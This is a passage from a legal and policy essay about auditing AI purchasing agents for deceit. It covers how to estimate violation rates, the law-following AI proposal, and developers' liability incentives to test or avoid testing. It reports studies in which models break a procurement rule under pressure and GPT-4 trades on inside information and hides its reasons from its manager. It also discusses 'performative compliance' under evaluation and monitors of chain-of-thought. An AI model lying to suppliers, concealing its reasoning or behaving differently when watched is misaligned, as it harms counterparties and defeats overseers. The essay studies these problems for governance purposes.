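That leaves the mental element. In *Law-Following AI*, a proposal to design AI agents to obey the law, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) doubt that the law needs to settle whether an AI agent really has mental states. They would ask which way of inferring or assigning mental states best protects people. Courts can't observe a human defendant's mind either, so they infer what the defendant knew from outward facts.

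Under one possible rule, an agent knows everything in its input. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the rule might extend to facts that a developer taught the model in later training or repeated often in its training data. They compare this to the rule that a company has notice of what is in its own records. Andon Labs similarly tests for lies by checking whether the true figure was in the model's context window. But an agent's input may contain hundreds of emails, and a price in one of the oldest may have no effect on what the agent writes. The rule would then count an honest mistake as a knowing lie.

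The agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, can be better evidence. If the agent notes that no rival has made an offer and then decides to claim that one has, an auditor has strong evidence that it lied knowingly. But Kolt and colleagues warn that methods of monitoring this reasoning are often unreliable and don't adequately capture the reasons for a model's outputs. If auditors counted a lie only when the written reasoning revealed it, a model that wrote less down would get a better score. O'Keefe and colleagues also mention interpretability research, which tries to relate a model's internal calculations to concepts that people understand. It might eventually help show whether a model treats a statement as false while making it.

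To assess an agent's intent, O'Keefe and colleagues look to the instructions it received and the methods its developer used to steer it. They also describe a view on which an intention is largely a plan or disposition to do what furthers some end and to avoid what frustrates it. An auditor can test for intention in this sense better than a judge who has only a single email, because the auditor can rerun a negotiation with one fact changed. For example, the supplier's prices could be fixed by law, so that no rival quote could lower them. If the agent invents quotes in the original version but never in the changed one, it is probably using them to get a lower price.

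### Building the scenarios and judging the runs

Decided cases are a good source of scenarios because they contain details an auditor might not think of. But honest transactions such as a routine reorder rarely lead to lawsuits, so nearly all of these cases involve something that went wrong. The auditor also needs scenarios based on ordinary negotiations.

Suppose the auditor builds three groups of scenarios for the cup-buying agent. In the routine scenarios, the agent reorders cups at about last month's price. In the pressure scenarios, the owner has set a target price below every quote and complains about costs. In the extreme scenarios, the café will close unless the price falls today, and the supplier has offered to match any rival's price.

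A short program could find many violations by comparing the prices in the agent's emails with the quotes in its records. Other statements need interpretation. The agent might report a genuine quote without saying it was for thinner cups, or write that other suppliers "have been more flexible" when it has contacted none. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) raises the question of whether an agent that follows the law should be a textualist, who goes by a rule's words, or a purposivist, who goes by its aim. The same question applies to the judge model. A textualist judge would probably accept the quote for thinner cups, while a purposivist one would probably count it as a lie. Courts sometimes treat a misleading half-truth as a false statement, so the auditor needs to check court decisions in similar cases as well as the definition of deceit.

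Once the judge has classified the runs, the auditor can calculate the model's violation propensity with the same weighted sum as for any other failure rate:

V = Σ f(s) × p(s).

Here s is a kind of situation, f(s) is its share of real use, and p(s) is the chance that the model violates the rule in it.

### One audit, three figures

Suppose the audit of the purchasing agent produces these results:

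| Situation | Runs | Lies | Rate of lying | Share of real negotiations | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 100 | 0 | 0% | 98% | 0% |
| Pressure | 200 | 4 | 2% | 1.9% | 0.038% |
| Extreme | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.020% |
| All | 500 | 44 | 8.8% | 100% | 0.058% |

Suppose also that a regulator will accept no more than one lie in 1,000 negotiations, or 0.1 per cent. The agent lied in 8.8 per cent of the runs, 88 times the limit. But when the runs are weighted to match real use, its estimated rate is 0.058 per cent, which is within the limit.

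But the weighted estimate uses a rate of zero for routine negotiations, and the auditor saw only 100 of them. By the rule of three, 100 runs without a lie show with 95 per cent confidence only that the agent lies in no more than about 3 per cent of routine negotiations. Because these make up 98 per cent of real use, they could add about 2.9 percentage points to V, which is 29 times the limit.

The raw figure is the easiest to reject as a forecast, because it depends on how the auditor divided up the runs. Choosing between 0.058 and 2.9 per cent is harder. The lower figure estimates how often the agent lies, and the higher one is how high that rate could be without the routine runs having revealed it.

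To bring the upper limit on V below 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need about 7,000 routine runs without a lie, even if the estimates of the other two rates were exactly right. Those estimates may well be wrong. An agent that lied in 4.5 per cent of negotiations under pressure would still have about a 5 per cent chance of telling no more than four lies in 200 runs, and its overall rate would be just above 0.1 per cent even if it never lied in routine negotiations. The shares of real use are also uncertain. If a recession raised the share of extreme situations from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of negotiations, the weighted rate would rise to about 0.118 per cent without any change in the model.

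The law of deceit gives the regulator no reason to prefer one figure to another, because a wholesaler who sues has to prove one lie, and nobody has to prove anything about negotiations that never took place. Borrowing the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", wouldn't help much. An agent that lies in 0.1 per cent of routine negotiations is only about two and a half times as likely to produce 100 clean runs as one that lies in 1 per cent. Whether the agent's true rate is more likely than not below 0.1 per cent therefore depends heavily on what the regulator believed about such agents before the test.

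### Nobody is deceived in a simulation

If a norm has nothing to apply to in a simulation, then all 44 lies are false sentences but not violations. According to this objection, V doesn't measure a propensity to violate anything.

Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents that take consequential actions in the world will "behaviorally either comply with or violate law", whatever their legal status. This would cover the agent's email to a real wholesaler, even though the agent has no legal duties, but not the audit, where there is no real wholesaler to deceive.

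People can use a rule to describe conduct that the rule doesn't govern. A trainee pilot who descends too low in a flight simulator endangers nobody and breaks no aviation law, but the examiner can still mark the exercise by the legal minimum altitude. Similarly, the auditor's finding means that in 40 of 200 extreme runs, the agent did what would have been deceit if the agent had been a person and a real supplier had believed the email and lost money as a result. That finding can be true even though no one has broken the law.

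This reply seems right about the description, but it requires the auditor to imagine the victim as well as a human in the agent's place, which is more than California's SB 53 requires.

One of these suppositions can also conflict with what happened in the run. If the agent's reasoning shows that it believed the supplier was simulated, it may not have been trying to mislead anyone. In that case, its false quote lacks the intent that deceit requires, although it may still be a warning sign. If 15 of the 40 extreme lies came with such reasoning, the auditor should report 25 clear violations and 15 doubtful ones.

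### Can the norm supply the weights or the limit?

If that reply succeeds, we can take the description of a violation from a norm, but not necessarily the weights or the tolerated rate.

The law of deceit forbids every lie, but it doesn't make a lying rate of zero a condition for being allowed to negotiate. People who have lied before may go on buying cups, and they must pay damages if they deceive someone again. No finite audit could show that an agent meets a limit of zero, and human buyers would fail it too. Suppose the café chain's human buyer invents a quote in one of every 200 negotiations. A limit of zero would exclude an agent with a true rate of 0.058 per cent, even though it would tell about 88 per cent fewer lies than the buyer.

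The workshop proceedings from Lawfare also consider how strictly an AI agent should obey the law. Drawing on research into perfect enforcement, they conclude that perfect obedience is probably not the right standard, at least for many laws. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. This is a better argument for tolerating a few parking offences than for tolerating lies, since few suppliers would object to a buyer that never deceived them. The tolerable rate of violations therefore varies between norms, and each norm needs its own argument.

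Legal sources offer some help with weights, because damages and sentences roughly indicate how serious a violation is. Suppose a lie under pressure costs a supplier $2,000 on average and a lie in an extreme situation costs $20,000. Extreme situations produce about a third of the agent's expected lies but 84 per cent of the expected losses, so a regulator concerned with losses would concentrate on them.

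No rule against lying specifies how often each situation occurs in the café trade. The workshop proceedings advise anyone assessing a test to ask whether its inputs represent what happens in the real world.

Some norms give more guidance on acceptable risk than the law of deceit does. Britain's test for self-driving vehicles requires an "acceptably low" risk, and the Hand formula provides a way to decide when a precaution is worth its burden. An auditor using one of these would still have to find the numbers. The law of deceit doesn't fully define a violation either, since the auditor chose the test for knowledge and the treatment of half-truths.

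### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build legal norms into agents. Their "law-following AI" would serve its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) but refuse to break the law for them. In the cup case, it would look for the best price but wouldn't invent a quote, even if the café's owner told it to. They call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments that use them, because legal immunities often protect officials from lawsuits afterwards.

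O'Keefe had introduced the idea in earlier forum posts. The first, *Law-Following AI 1*, defined a law-following AI as one that obeys a set of human rules as if they applied to it as they would to a person. The 2025 article further argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily making them legal persons or giving them rights. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by imagining a knife that could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade. They think it would be reasonable to require the knife to do so.

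If legislators accepted this, the purchasing agent could break the law by deceiving a real wholesaler, and nobody would need to imagine a human in its place. The change would matter less for an audit, because a simulated supplier still couldn't be a victim.

The workshop proceedings summarise several reasons for aligning agents with law rather than with moral values. Democratic legislatures have more authority to set constraints than the staff of an AI company. Laws also come from a fairly small set of recognised sources, tend to be more precise than moral principles, and come with procedures for settling disputes about their meaning. Those procedures are particularly useful to auditors, who can look up what courts have decided if they disagree about whether a half-truth is deceit, but may never resolve a disagreement about whether it is unkind.

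Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal part of the proposal but doubts the technical part. Spanish law already allows lawsuits and regulatory fines against some entities without legal personhood, such as investment funds. British authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund, also lack corporate personality and need approval before they operate. Hernandez Delgado suggests that similar arrangements could work for AI agents.

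The technical objection is that O'Keefe and colleagues don't explain why it would be easier to make a model reliably follow the law than any other set of values. Hernandez Delgado fears "performative compliance", in which an agent appears to follow the law during evaluation and stops when oversight weakens. This problem is serious, but it would affect an agent trained on moral principles just as much, so it is a reason not to certify an agent on the basis of one test rather than a reason to reject law as the target. Hernandez Delgado recommends testing whether behaviour differs between contexts, monitoring agents after release, and restricting what they can do.

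A second objection concerns the letter and the spirit of the law. If developers train an agent to satisfy the exact wording of a rule, it may do the closest thing to the forbidden act that the wording permits. An agent that never states a price missing from its records could still tell the wholesaler that it "would be surprised" by what others charge. If developers instead train the agent to follow the rule's purpose, Hernandez Delgado argues, it needs the moral and social judgement that relying on law was supposed to avoid. That seems too pessimistic for a rule such as the one against deceit, where many decided cases show what the purpose requires. The argument is more convincing for rules that depend on what is fair or reasonable.

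Law-following AI also needs a tolerated rate. As Hernandez Delgado describes the proposal, an agent would need certification that it met a defined threshold of legal alignment before deployment in high-risk settings. According to the workshop proceedings, the policy requires a way to decide whether an agent is "sufficiently law following". O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to comply "rigorously", but a regulator can't tell from that word whether 0.058 per cent is low enough.

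### A probability or a guarantee

Kolt and colleagues survey legal alignment, the field that studies how to design AI systems in accordance with law. One choice they say designers face is the level of assurance, for which they offer two options, probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees.

A probabilistic specification might require 95 per cent confidence that the agent lies in no more than 0.1 per cent of negotiations. An audit can support such a claim if it has enough runs and good estimates of real use. A formal guarantee is a proof that a system cannot do a certain thing. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will never deceive a supplier, but a developer could put an ordinary program between the agent and its outbox to block any message that attributes a price to a rival unless the records contain a matching quote. If the program works correctly, it stops invented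 prices in both routine and extreme situations, so nobody has to estimate how common the extreme ones are.

The guarantee covers only the rule the programmer wrote. The program would let through a false claim that the wholesaler's competitors are "much cheaper", and it would block a genuine price that the café's owner heard by telephone and forgot to record. For a purchasing agent, it probably makes sense to block invented prices with a program and audit for the vaguer lies that the program can't detect.

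Guaranteeing strict compliance may not even be desirable for every law. Kolt and colleagues regard legal compliance as a lower bound on good behaviour, but they also note that the law excuses some violations, such as those necessary to prevent a greater harm. A system that could never break a minor rule might cause more harm than one that occasionally did.

### Experiments on rule-breaking

Researchers have begun to measure how readily AI agents break rules at work. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (August 2026), Okamoto, Erol and Erol tested 12 models as a purchasing assistant called Penny in a company's simulated chat system. Penny had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The system prompt described a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. Three suppliers charged between $2,800 and $3,100 but lacked an environmental certificate. The two certified suppliers charged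 $5,200 and $5,800, delivered more slowly and offered lower quality.

The researchers varied the wording of the rule and the information about penalties, and ran each combination 25 times per model. They counted a run as compliant if the model chose a certified supplier. Across the 12 basic combinations, the models' compliance rates ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent. Neither general benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted a model's compliance rate.

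Ten of the 12 models complied in every counted run when told that the regulation "requires" certified suppliers, with no mention of a fine. Adding a small fine made some of them comply less often. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 per cent when it was told that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. The fine equalled the price difference between the cheapest supplier and the cheapest certified one, so with a low chance of being caught, breaking the rule saved money on average. With a larger fine and a likely audit, compliance returned to 100 per cent. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop in compliance to a study of daycare centres, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

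Pressure from people in the company also greatly reduced compliance. With a neutrally worded rule, a small fine and an urgent deadline, no model complied more than 9 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to full compliance, and three models stayed at zero. Compliance by xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 8 to 92 per cent when the prompt mentioned that another company had been fined.

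These results are strong evidence that a model's tendency to break a rule depends on its circumstances, but the overall percentages are a poor measure of lawbreaking. In a third of the basic combinations, the researchers told the model that the regulation was not mandatory and that the company could still use any supplier. A model that then bought the cheapest toner did nothing illegal according to the prompt, yet the researchers counted it as non-compliant. In another third, they told the model that a regulation existed but did not command anything. Varying the wording made sense because the researchers wanted to know what makes models comply, but an auditor measuring violations would have to exclude purchases that the rule allowed.

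The overall figures also give each combination roughly the same weight, although a real company might always phrase its rules as commands and never mention fines. The results under a command matter most for that company, and they look much better, but 25 runs without a violation still can't rule out a violation rate of about 11 per cent. Okamoto and colleagues warn that results from single combinations are uncertain, and they base their claims about each model on pooled results. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight, which means companies can run and adapt them themselves, so the study doesn't establish how the most advanced commercial models would behave.

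The models' explanations are relevant to the mental element. In 96 per cent of 6,743 non-compliant runs, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning and recommended an uncertified supplier anyway. In those runs, an auditor could easily show that the model had taken the rule into account. The remaining 4 per cent didn't mention it. The models that broke the rule least often weren't the most likely to mention it when they did. Mistral Small, one of the more compliant models, had the highest share of silent violations, at 7.4 per cent.

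This openness made a simple check possible. When a simulated employee asked "can you double-check that?", models that had chosen an uncertified supplier often corrected themselves, while most that had complied kept their choice. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, was an exception. The question tended to make its compliant answers worse.

An agent can hide its reasons from the people it works for. Okamoto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as a stock trader under pressure from its manager to perform better. The model made an illegal trade on inside information, then hid its reasons in its report to the manager. Strong instructions against such trading made the deception less common but didn't eliminate it. An auditor who had read only the reports to the manager would have missed the evidence that the model acted knowingly.

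## Audit findings as evidence, and what liability does to the incentive to look

An auditor may read a model's reasoning to find out whether it lied knowingly. If the model later cheats a real wholesaler, the wholesaler's lawyer will want to read that reasoning too. Each side in a US lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, so tests that a developer never published may still reach a jury. A developer that expects this has good reasons to test carefully, but also a reason to skip some tests.

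### Three uses for an audit in court

Suppose the wholesaler sues the developer in a state whose courts have adopted Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care, which covers purely financial loss. An audit before release had found that the model invented bids in 20 per cent of extreme scenarios. The wholesaler can use the audit to argue that the developer knew about the danger. The argument is strong because the tested behaviour closely resembles the wrong that followed, as the employee's earlier lie did in the PJT case.

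The developer can use the same audit as evidence of care. If it retrained the model and a second audit found invented bids in only 2 per cent of the same scenarios, a jury might well conclude that it had behaved responsibly. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a developer that takes precautions benefits in two ways, because its models injure fewer people and it is less likely to be found careless when they do injure someone.

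If the developer did no audit, the wholesaler can argue that a careful developer would have done one. Courts generally treat a departure from an industry's safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, so the more developers audit their models, the harder it is to justify not auditing. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary standards for AI already have some legal force. A developer also can't safely rely on its competitors being equally lax. They describe a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio. This was common practice, but the court found a breach anyway because a radio cost so little compared with the lost cargo.

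US rules of evidence slightly favour the claimant. A claimant can usually put a developer's own statements before the jury as proof that they are true. A developer offering its own report for the same purpose generally needs a witness or an exception to the rule against hearsay (statements made outside court). Another rule stops claimants from proving carelessness by showing that a company made its product safer after an injury, partly so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs, but it doesn't protect an audit done before the injury.

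### How claimants use OpenAI's tests

The parents' original complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by one day. Ramakrishnan reports further allegations that the change squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). Several later complaints against OpenAI make similar claims. One, by First County Bank, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

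*Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a San Francisco case over the death of 24-year-old Alice Carrier, includes claims for defective design and negligence. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that the claimant's lawyers count at least 18 related cases of death or serious injury in California's state courts.

In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI also relies on its tests, saying that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including on mental health, and that its public safety scorecard shows the model passed. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which an AI developer had argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. In each case the developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, which is hard to prove without records of testing.

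A passed test helps the developer only if it covered a situation similar to the one that led to the harm. A model that responds safely to a single question about suicide may respond differently after months of conversation, so a jury would have to consider which scenarios were tested as well as how the model scored.

Some claimants also cite a developer's own safety standards against it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a complaint alleging that GPT-4o encouraged a user to take increasingly dangerous amounts and combinations of drugs. According to the complaint, this advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics". The metrics could help show that OpenAI considered such advice dangerous. But if other courts follow *Walters*, one failure to meet a developer's standard won't by itself prove that the developer was careless.

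### Would the missing test have helped?

A claimant who complains of a skipped audit must also satisfy the but-for test by showing that the harm would not have happened if the audit had been done. The claim fails if the audit would have missed the problem, or if the developer would have seen the result and released the model anyway. Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who favours strict liability, thinks this requirement will make it difficult to hold developers liable, because nobody can trace causation through a model's inner workings.

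Ramakrishnan replies that courts often make causation easier to prove in such situations. When a company fails to warn of a danger, for example, some courts presume that the injured person would have followed a warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. This rule would help the wholesaler if the developer had skipped a test for lying in negotiations, but much less if the developer had merely done too little testing overall.

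Experiments with planted faults could also help answer this question. In AuditBench, the AI investigator succeeded more than half the time with the best tool, but only about a third of the time with ordinary conversation. If those rates applied to the cup case, the missing audit would more likely than not have found the fault, but only if a careful developer would have used the best tool.

Weil's second objection is that negligence law can't deal with behaviour that current science is unable to predict or prevent, because the developer took every available precaution. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model can itself be careless if the remaining risk is too high. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Similarly, a developer that can't make its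 model honest enough can keep it off the market, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The cost of finding out

Companies often have commercial reasons not to test a dangerous product, since a bad result can damage their reputation. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits strengthens those reasons. Test records may help a company prove that it took care, but they may also help claimants prove that the product can cause the injury and that the company knew this. A company that knew of a serious risk may have to pay punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation to punish outrageous conduct.

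Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its purchasing agent has a serious propensity for fraud, which would cost suppliers $100 million. The expected harm is $10 million. An audit would cost $2 million and would find the fault if it existed, and the developer could then remove it for $5 million. The expected cost of auditing and repairing is therefore $2 million + 0.1 × $5 million, or $2.5 million. But fraud is hard to detect and to trace to a model, so suppose suppliers would recover only 20 per cent of their losses if the developer didn't audit. Its expected damages would then be 0.1 × 0.2 × $100 million, or $2 million. The developer would save $500,000 by not auditing, and suppliers would be left with expected unrecovered losses of $8 million.

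This incentive exists in other industries, but regulators there often require companies to test their products and report dangers. Ramakrishnan expects it to be stronger in AI development, which has no comparable regime. The argument doesn't depend on AI companies caring only about money. Anthropic chose to search its old transcripts for break-ins and publish the results, which suggests that AI companies sometimes look when they could have avoided it. But Ramakrishnan thinks it would be unwise to assume that they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

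Strict liability would not solve the problem. Claimants would no longer need evidence of carelessness to win compensation, but that evidence would still matter for punitive damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become more damaging to the developer than before. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If it runs the model on its own computers, its logs may show that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack, but if it publishes the weights, the victims may never prove which model the criminal used. The developer therefore has a perverse reason to choose the riskier release under either rule, though under negligence it also has to worry that a court will find that choice careless.

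### Is ignorance a good defence?

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic and argue that good safety records reduce responsible developers' liability. They cite research by Decker and Rauhut on nuclear energy, in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough risk management records can significantly reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. They contrast this with Japan before the Fukushima disaster, where other researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

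A company's own lawyers may also encourage testing. Ramakrishnan notes that under a negligence rule, a lawyer can tell executives that following best practice in testing will give the company some protection in court. Avoiding tests also doesn't stop claimants from investigating. Lawyers who sue carmakers, for example, have sometimes uncovered defects that led to recalls.

The best reply to the incentive problem is that failing to investigate can itself be negligent. Suppose courts in the example above treat the missing audit as carelessness and require less proof of causation, so that victims recover 60 per cent of their losses instead of 20. Skipping the audit would then cost the developer $6 million on average, more than the $2.5 million for auditing and repair.

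This reply is less convincing when the developer can't fully repair what it finds. Suppose the $5 million repair prevents only half of the losses, and the audit report helps victims recover 90 per cent of the rest. Looking then costs the developer $2.5 million + 0.1 × 0.9 × $50 million, or $7 million, so it would again rather not look. Yet the audit and repair would prevent $5 million of expected harm for $2.5 million. If the jury accepted the partial repair as reasonable care, the developer would owe nothing for the remaining losses and looking would be worthwhile. How juries treat developers that find a problem but only reduce it may therefore matter as much as how they treat developers that never looked. If juries heavily punish developers for partial repairs, developers will be most reluctant to look for faults they don't know how to fix, which are probably the ones others most need to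 know about.

### Liability and safety regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability works better if companies know more than regulators about the risks and benefits of what they do, because a poorly informed regulator may require too much care or too little. Liability is also usually cheaper to run, since courts act only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to supervise everybody. Regulation works better if companies couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue.

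| Consideration | What it favours | Invented bids | A disaster that would bankrupt the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk | Liability, if companies know more | The developer, if it has run audits | The developer, if it has run audits |
| Whether the company could pay | Regulation, if it couldn't | It probably could | It couldn't |
| Whether victims would sue | Regulation, if many wouldn't | Many would never discover the lie | Probably, though they might struggle to prove which model was responsible |
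| Cost of running the system | Usually liability | A lawsuit may cost more than the loss | Inspections cost little compared with the harm |

The case for regulation is much stronger for disasters than for invented bids. In both cases, though, the first consideration favours liability less than it appears to. AI developers are better placed than any regulator to understand their models, but Ramakrishnan argues that liability may discourage them from doing so. Requiring audits would address this directly, even if the regulator did not know what they would find.

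In another 1984 article, Shavell modelled the joint use of regulation and liability, in which a regulator sets a fairly modest minimum for every company and liability encourages those that pose unusual risks to do more. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly see tort law as a useful supplement to AI regulation. They point out that a final judgment can take years or decades and that the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims first, so courts issue few rulings to guide developers.

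### A harm larger than the company

Suppose a developer with assets of $50 billion plans to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $500 billion, or $5 billion. But a court can't make the developer pay more than it has, so its expected liability is only 0.01 × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. If a $1 billion precaution would remove the risk, society would gain a net $4 billion, but the precaution would cost the developer $0.5 billion more than it saved in expected liability, so the developer has no financial reason to take it.

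A negligence rule wouldn't change this result, because escaping all liability would still save the developer only $0.5 billion. But Ramakrishnan argues that negligence often gives better incentives than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety regimes to guard against a $200 billion disaster. The expected values below are calculated from those figures.

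| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Expected damages if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the basic regime is the cheapest for the developer, at $60 million including expected damages. Under negligence, if courts accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer can pay $50 million for it and owe nothing after a disaster. It will therefore choose the advanced regime, which halves the risk.

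The comprehensive regime would be best for society, with a total cost of $400 million including expected harm. On these figures, negligence liability would not give the developer enough incentive to adopt it, although Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive would be significant. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, the developer could spend $200 million to comply or choose the basic regime and accept $50 million in expected damages, which is far cheaper. A stricter standard of care would make the developer less careful than a more lenient one, because the developer would give up trying to meet it.

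The prospect of bankruptcy may also make a developer reckless after a disaster. Lawsuits take years, and a company that expects the judgment to bankrupt it has little more to lose by taking risks in the meantime. Ramakrishnan worries that it might race to build an even more powerful model, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that didn't happen

Weil has proposed making developers pay for such risks before a disaster, while they still have the money. If a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been catastrophic, he would let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk, even without proof of malice.

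In the $500 billion example, a court could never recover $450 billion of the harm, an expected loss of $4.5 billion. Suppose the same fault also has a 50 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident in which people stop the model early. To make the developer bear that expected loss, a court would have to award $9 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident. The developer's total expected liability would then be about $5 billion, and it would be willing to spend $1 billion on a precaution that removed both risks.

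The award would be 900 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so this one would be hard to defend. A developer might also find it cheaper to prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely.

Calculating the award may be even harder. The $9 billion depends on the 1 per cent chance of disaster, and one small accident is very weak evidence for that figure. An audit could provide better evidence, but a developer that expected courts to use its audits to calculate awards would have a much stronger reason not to run them. To avoid this, courts would have to assume a high risk whenever a developer had no credible tests of its own.

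### Whether insurance would help

A legislature could require developers to carry insurance, which would give victims more money to claim and insurers a reason to demand audits. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw on cybersecurity to explain why they doubt that liability and insurance can do enough to make AI safe. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, they found that after data breaches, lawyers often discouraged investigators from putting their findings in writing, for fear that claimants would obtain them. If AI developers' lawyers gave the same advice about audits, insurers would know little about the risks they were covering.

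Insurance payouts are also limited. Kierans and colleagues explain that the US Price-Anderson Act caps liability for a nuclear power accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims would receive that money quickly, but the cap doesn't reduce the harm an accident could do.

### Penalties for failing to look

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider four changes, all of which would apply after a successful lawsuit. A developer would pay extra damages or a penalty if it hadn't discovered and disclosed the harmful incident. It would also pay more if it hadn't employed competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, a developer's officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to employ such experts. The fourth change would penalise a developer, and possibly its officers and directors, for not using a precaution that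 at least one comparable developer used and that might have prevented the catastrophe.

The second proposal could work well in the fraud example. Doubling the damages for a developer that hadn't hired an independent auditor would raise the expected cost of not auditing from $2 million to $4 million, which is more than the $2.5 million cost of auditing and repair. But if victims could recover only 5 per cent of their losses, doubling the damages would raise that expected cost only from $0.5 million to $1 million, and the developer still wouldn't audit. Personal liability might do more to prevent catastrophes, because directors who have little to lose from the company's bankruptcy may still fear losing their own homes.

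Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change could fully counteract the incentives that liability creates, and concludes that the law should require developers to investigate their models' risks, with independent parties checking that they do so before anyone is harmed. This is a change from a 2024 newspaper article, in which Ramakrishnan suggested that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities, which were emerging by 2026, had not yet appeared.

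### Europe's Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness. If they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective.

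The court must make the same presumption if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. When technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that the defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

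A developer that never audited its model has no audit to disclose, so the disclosure rule on its own could encourage ignorance. The directive partly deals with this by limiting one of the company's defences. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available anywhere at the time. What the company itself knew doesn't matter, so a developer couldn't use its own ignorance as a defence if a competitor's published audit method would have revealed the fault.

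The directive wouldn't help the wholesaler. Only natural persons can claim under it, and it covers injury and damage to property or data but not a purely financial loss.

### California's SB 813

California's legislature first considered rewarding audits with protection from lawsuits. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version of the bill would have given civil immunity for harm caused by a model certified by a private body that the attorney general had designated. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises another version, under which a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

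Neither protection survived in the version that became law on 9 September 2026. Under that version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. The developer can tell the jury that it had an audit, and the claimant can reply that the auditor never tested the behaviour that caused the injury.

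Removing the immunity was sensible because a clean audit reveals little about situations the auditor left out. An immune developer would have had no further financial reason to correct a fault the certifying body had missed, and its victims would have had nobody to sue. But the final Act gives developers only a weak reason to look for faults. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor, so a developer that expects bad results can avoid an audit.

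The Act may still improve the audits that developers choose to have. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A designated auditor may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result.

### Illinois's SB 315

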